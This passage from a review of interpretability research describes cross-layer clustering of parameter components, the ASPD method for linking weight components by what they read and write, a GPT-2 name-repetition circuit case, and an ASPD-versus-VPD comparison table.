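Mayner's original protocol also produced no verdict, because it required that no document contribute to both the data for choosing settings and the test data, and the shuffled Pile has no document labels. Before computing any test results, Mayner amended the protocol to require only that no identical sequence appear in both sets, so different passages from the same document still could. This probably matters little for the comparison, since the data for choosing settings were used to choose one number of clusters for all the affinities. A bigger limitation is that all the results come from one decomposition of one small model.

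### Clusters for entities and tense

*Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* reports clusters that span several layers of small language models. The texts on which these clusters are most active suggest functions such as tracking important entities and handling verb tense. The paper presents these functions as hypotheses for causal tests.

Clusters need further tests because their top examples can hide a second feature that activates them less strongly. Components in different layers might also respond to past-tense verbs without passing information to one another. If a cluster handles tense, removing it should change the verb forms the model predicts and leave most other predictions unchanged.

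### Linking parts by what they read and write

*Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026) introduces activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), which connects parts across layers without clustering them. ASPD learns sparse activation features, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and pairs each with one rank-one component of a weight matrix. The component is on exactly when its feature is active.

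The paper then scores how strongly component 1 feeds a later component 2:

interaction = average(g₂ × e₁) × (u₁ · v₂)

Here e₁ is how much component 1 writes, and g₂ is 1 when component 2 is on and 0 when it is off. The first factor measures joint activity, and the second measures whether component 2 reads the direction that component 1 writes. Two components that are active together still score near zero if neither reads what the other writes. A component can also be linked to several circuits.

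The score can't replace every kind of grouping, because two subcomponents of the same matrix act in parallel and never feed into each other. For example, it can't join the two halves of the identity layer or the 11 value subcomponents in the copying model.

The researchers applied ASPD to all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small, using 442,368 components, and looked for a circuit known from earlier work that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found components that detect repeated names and followed their links to a later attention head that helps the model avoid repeating "John". Removing one pair of components from that head largely suppressed its attention to the repeated name. Knowing the circuit beforehand made it much easier to recognise. Some components were too broad, such as one for "token following a name" where the researchers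 expected one for the token after "John".

The paper also compares ASPD with VPD on one matrix from each of three models. It uses a similar odd-one-out test in which guessing scores 0.20. Overlap is the average share of two components' active tokens on which both are active:

| Model | ASPD score | VPD score | ASPD overlap | VPD overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
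| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

On the two larger models, VPD's components were no easier to interpret than chance, and they overlapped so much that co-activation would give little basis for clustering them. Developers of a rival method ran this comparison, and VPD is sensitive to its settings, so better tuning might improve these results. Still, nobody has shown that VPD gives good causal importances in models of this size.

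ASPD gives up VPD's protection against invented parts, because its training doesn't require the components to add up to the original weights or the inactive ones to be removable in any combination. Because ASPD ties each component to a learned activation feature, it may also merge features that occur together, as sparse autoencoders tend to. Linking components afterwards can't undo that merging.
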